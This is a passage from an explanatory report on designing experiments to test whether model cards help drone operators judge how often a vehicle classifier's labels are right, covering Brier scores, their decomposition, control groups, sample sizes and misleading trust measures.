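The operator's answer doesn't affect the last term, and (p − q)² is zero only if p equals q. Operators therefore get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they actually believe, whatever it is. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Marusich and colleagues used the Brier score, which is strictly proper, to check the uncertainty information in their experiments.

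Other formulas that look reasonable can reward exaggeration. The table shows what an operator who believes 0.60 should expect under two of them.

| Stated probability | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, this operator does best to claim certainty.

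The organisers could pay each operator £10 minus £10 times their Brier score, so that a score of 0.24 earns £7.60. A prize for only the best few would undo the benefit, because an operator who needs luck to win has a reason to gamble on extreme answers. The skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues had this weakness because it paid a bonus only to the top 10%.

Bets can also fail to reward people for judging exactly how sure they are. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested ways to improve people's calibration about their own answers. One was to let people bet up to 10 coins on each answer, winning or losing the amount they bet. The bets did not significantly improve calibration. The researchers suggest that losing coins may not have been motivating enough, but the odds also gave people no reason to distinguish between being 55% and 95% sure, since betting all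 10 coins maximised their expected winnings in both cases.

### Splitting the Brier score

A lower Brier score shows that estimates have improved, but not how. Suppose an operator uses only a few different probabilities. Let n<sub>k</sub> be the number of labels to which the operator gives the probability p<sub>k</sub>, o<sub>k</sub> the share of those labels that are right, and ō the share of all N labels that are right. The score then splits into three parts:

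$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}}$$

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability an operator states and how often the labels given that probability are right. Resolution, which lowers the Brier score, is higher when labels given different probabilities differ widely in how often they are right. Outcome uncertainty depends only on the cases. If 95% of the labels in a test are right, it is below 0.05, so even an unskilled operator can get a good Brier score. This is why all the groups should judge the same cases.

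Suppose the classifier labels 100 vehicles and gets 60 right, 45 of the 50 on the open road and 15 of the 50 in the village.

| What the operator states | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 every time | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 on the road, 0.30 in the village | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
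| 1.00 on the road, 0.50 in the village | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.175 |

An operator who switches from stating 0.90 every time to stating 0.60 every time becomes perfectly calibrated but gains no resolution. Under the unit's 0.70 rule for reporting a truck, this operator stops filing 40 false reports and 60 correct ones, and instead sends the drone for a second look all 100 times. An operator who states 0.90 on the road and 0.30 in the village files 50 reports, of which only 5 are false.

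The operator who states 1.00 and 0.50 is overconfident in both places, yet has a better Brier score than the one who always states 0.60. That operator also files the same 50 reports as the one who states 0.90 and 0.30, so better calibration alone may be of little use. A single accuracy figure on a model card can mainly improve calibration. To improve resolution, the information has to help operators tell which labels are more likely to be right, as separate error rates for lorries or separate counts for the road and the village might.

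### Ruling out other explanations

If the classifier is overconfident, almost any warning will seem to improve operators' calibration. Suppose its scores are all 0.90 but only 60% of its labels are right, and a vague warning makes operators subtract 0.20 from every score. Their Brier score improves from 0.33 to 0.25, although they have learned nothing specific about the classifier. If the classifier is instead underconfident, with scores of 0.60 and 80% of its labels right, the same warning worsens their Brier score from 0.20 to 0.32.

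The test should therefore include both scores that are too low and scores that are too high. The organisers can produce both from one classifier by dividing its logits by different temperatures, which leaves the predicted labels unchanged. Each operator sees only one version, and any model card they receive describes that version. If the information is useful, operators should raise their estimates when the scores are too low and lower them when the scores are too high.

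Reading anything about the classifier might also make operators more careful, or more confident, as longer explanations did in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Operators who don't receive the card should therefore read a text of the same length that contains no information about the classifier's performance, such as a description of its file format. Tests of the other two kinds of information need the same control.

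Some cases should come from unfamiliar conditions, such as the snow-covered quarry. An operator with a count from the road may wrongly apply it there, so information that helps on familiar cases could make these estimates worse. The organisers should choose these cases in advance and report their results separately.

Time pressure matters because an operator watching a live feed may not have time to consult a model card. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) describes a study in which people with a heavier workload relied more on the system. The organisers could allow 10 seconds per case in half the test and unlimited time in the other half, and vary which half comes first.

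The participants should be people who do the job. Wischnewski's team reviewed 96 publications on calibrating trust in automated systems. Of 61 laboratory studies, 29 explicitly recruited students and only 8 recruited experts. They found no field studies. Trained operators may already know much of what a model card would tell them, or they may have habits that a card doesn't change.

### How many operators and cases

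Each operator judges many cases, and answers from the same person tend to resemble one another, so 50 operators judging 50 cases each don't produce 2,500 independent results. A simple remedy is to calculate one Brier score per operator and compare those scores.

Suppose operators' underlying Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, and each operator's squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 across cases. The table shows roughly how many operators the organisers need for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level.

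| Cases per operator | Operators with the card | Operators without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68 | 68 |
| 50 | 51 | 51 |
| 100 | 46 | 46 |
| 200 | 43 | 43 |

Once each operator has about 50 cases, recruiting more operators helps more than adding cases. Because of the three coin tosses, the organisers can use the same 102 operators to test the local count and the datasheet too. To find out whether the card helps more when operators lack a count, they would need about four times as many operators, again assuming they want to detect a difference of 0.05.

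If every operator judges the same 20 trucks, the result may not hold for other trucks, however many operators take part. The analysis should therefore allow for chance differences between vehicles as well as between operators.

#### Small samples make calibration look worse

Operators use many different probabilities, such as 0.62 and 0.65, so analysts have to group the answers into bins. With few answers per bin, chance alone creates gaps between the stated probabilities and the share of labels that are right. If a perfectly calibrated operator judges 100 cases spread over 10 bins, the measured calibration error will be about 0.02 instead of zero. Chance also inflates resolution by a similar amount, so the two errors largely cancel out in the total. The Brier score can be calculated without bins, so it is the better choice for the main result.

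The problem is worse for the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps without squaring them. Ma and colleagues calculated each participant's ECE from 20 answers. With that many answers, a perfectly calibrated person whose answers fall evenly into five bins between 50% and 100% would still have an average ECE of about 0.16. Someone who always states 75% and is right 75% of the time would average only about 0.08. An exercise that merely made people use fewer different numbers could therefore seem to improve their calibration.

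#### Averages can hide individual errors

Suppose one operator always puts the probability that a label is right at 0.90, another always puts it at 0.30, and 60% of the labels are right. Their average estimate is 0.60, which looks perfectly calibrated, but each has a Brier score of 0.33. The organisers should score each operator before averaging. They should also report how many operators got worse, because a model card that helps most operators may still mislead some.

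### Measures that can give the wrong answer

Few studies use a design like this. Most measure trust, agreement with the model or the accuracy of final decisions, and each of these can improve when operators' estimates don't.

According to the review by Wischnewski and colleagues, the most common method is to check whether people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. The reviewers point out that this is only a relative measure. Suppose one classifier is right 90% of the time and another 40%, and operators estimate 95% and 80%. Researchers using this method would count the operators as calibrated because they ranked the two correctly, even though they overrate the second classifier by 40 points. Some studies instead use the correlation between trust and reliability, but that stays the same if everyone adds 10 points to every estimate.

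Questionnaires may also measure trust poorly. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) concludes that methods for measuring trust often lack objectivity, reliability and validity. In the experiment by Ventura and colleagues, ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so a rise in one could easily reflect a change in another. A questionnaire also can't show whether trust changed by the right amount, as Chen and Sundar's study illustrates.

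#### Agreement with the model

Other researchers count how often people follow the model. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers use such counts to measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance, although the two are different concepts. Yin and colleagues, for example, measured how often people switched to the model's answer, which doesn't show how likely they thought it was to be right. Wischnewski's team observes that people may also follow a system just to save effort.

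*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes a study that treated trust as appropriate when people's ratings matched a robot's reliability and so did the share of its recommendations they followed. Matching the share is a poor target because an operator can do it by following recommendations at random. Suppose a classifier with two classes is right about 70 of 100 vehicles. An operator who follows it on 70 vehicles chosen at random and overrides it on the other 30 matches its reliability but gets only 58 vehicles right (49 labels correctly followed and 9 correctly overridden), 12 fewer than by following the classifier every time.

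Guo and Wu's team offers a better way to analyse agreement, which separates reliance loss, caused by following the AI too often or too rarely, from discrimination loss, caused by following it on the wrong cases. Suppose an analyst with a sharper screen disagrees with the classifier about 100 vehicles, and one of the two is right each time. As before, the classifier is right about 45 of 50 on the road and 15 of 50 in the village. The ideal policy is to follow it only on the road, which gives 80 right answers.

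An analyst who follows the classifier 70 times can get at most 72 answers right, by following it on all 50 road vehicles and 20 of those in the village. If the analyst picks the 70 at random, the expected number right is 54, which is 26 below the best possible score of 80. Of those 26 lost answers, 8 are reliance loss (80 − 72) and 18 are discrimination loss (72 − 54). An analyst who followed the classifier 50 times, the ideal number, but chose those 50 at random would get only 50 right on average.

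The distinction changed how Guo, Wu and colleagues interpreted an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main calculation exaggerates this loss because it assumes that an ideal decision-maker could know the right answer to every question, but Guo, Wu and colleagues report that a more cautious calculation supported their conclusions.

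Reliance loss and discrimination loss resemble calibration error and resolution, but they describe choices, which don't reveal the probabilities behind them. In another experiment that Guo and Wu's team reanalysed, people estimated the probability that a defendant would be arrested again and also predicted yes or no, but no fixed rule connected the two answers.

### When the measures disagree

Experiments by Ma and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters. Participants read profiles from census records, predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000, and stated their confidence, from 50% to 100%. Ma and colleagues measured calibration alongside agreement, accuracy and participants' opinions of themselves. The experiments concern people's confidence in their own answers, whereas the drone operator has to judge a classifier's labels.

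In the first experiment, 94 people gave their own answers, then saw an AI's predictions and could change their answers. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 cases, and about half the participants also saw its confidence. Those who did made fewer wrong final decisions when the AI was wrong, but more when it was right. Neither their calibration nor their overall accuracy changed significantly. Measuring only over-reliance would have made the confidence display look successful.

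The second experiment had 241 participants and no AI. One group had to think of reasons why each answer might be wrong, and another placed the bets described above. A third group did 20 practice cases beforehand, with feedback on whether their confidence matched their results, and a fourth had no help. The groups that considered opposing reasons or received feedback were better calibrated than the group without help. Yet the group without help rated its own confidence as more appropriate than those two groups rated theirs, so asking people how well calibrated they were would have led to the opposite conclusion.

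In the third experiment, 117 people made predictions with the AI's help, about half of them after a feedback session. Those who had received feedback were better calibrated, but they agreed with the AI and switched to its answers about as often as the others. When they disagreed with the AI, however, they more often went with whichever side was more confident, a difference that counting agreements would not have shown.

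Final accuracy could also have misled the researchers. It was higher after feedback, but so was the accuracy of people's first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's. Those first answers were right 78% of the time, slightly more often than the AI's, which were right 75% of the time. When people and the AI initially disagreed, feedback made no significant difference to the accuracy of the final decision. Much of the gain may therefore have come from people being better at the task rather than from better use of the AI.

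This also casts some doubt on the improvement in calibration. People in the feedback group had practised on 20 extra cases and seen the right answers. If people are overconfident, becoming more accurate narrows the gap between their confidence and their accuracy, even if they have learned nothing about their own limits. A fairer comparison group would have done the same practice and seen the right answers, but received no feedback on their confidence. A test of model cards needs the same kind of comparison group, because operators may get better at recognising trucks while they learn about the classifier.

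### A test for one organisation

An organisation that is about to issue a model card doesn't need eight groups. It can run a smaller test in seven steps:

1. Choose one model version and save a random sample of 100 labels from the places where operators will work. Establish the truth for each without the model's help. None of these vehicles should appear in the results on the card.
2. Divide the cases at random into two sets of 50. Half the operators judge the first set before the second, and the rest do the reverse, so that a difference in difficulty doesn't look like an effect of the card.
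3. In the first round, show everyone only the images, labels and scores. Ask for a probability on each case, explain the scoring rule, and give no feedback.
4. Give the card to half the operators, chosen at random. The others get a document of the same length with no performance information, and receive the card after the test.
5. Run the second round with the other set of cases. If operators will normally read the card weeks before a mission, leave a similar gap.
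6. Calculate each operator's change in Brier score, and compare the average change in the two groups.
7. Split the scores into their three parts to see what changed.

The organisation should decide before the first round how large an improvement would justify issuing the card. The first round also makes the comparison more precise, because its results let the analysis remove lasting differences between operators. Under the earlier assumptions, each group needs about 31 people instead of 51 if the card's benefit varies between operators with a standard deviation of 0.05. A unit with only 12 operators can't get a clear answer alone, because its result would be uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction. Several units could pool their results if they use the same cases and card.

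Suppose the test produces these averages, with an outcome uncertainty of 0.24 throughout:

| Group and round | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card group, before | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Card group, after | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Comparison group, before | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Comparison group, after | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

The card group improved by 0.07 and the comparison group by 0.02, so the best estimate of the card's effect is 0.05. Without a comparison group, the estimate would have been 0.07. The whole improvement is in calibration, meaning that operators learned how often the classifier is right but became no better at telling which labels to believe. The organisation might get the same benefit more easily by correcting the scores on the screen, and could then rewrite the card to give separate error rates for lorries, dusk and snow.
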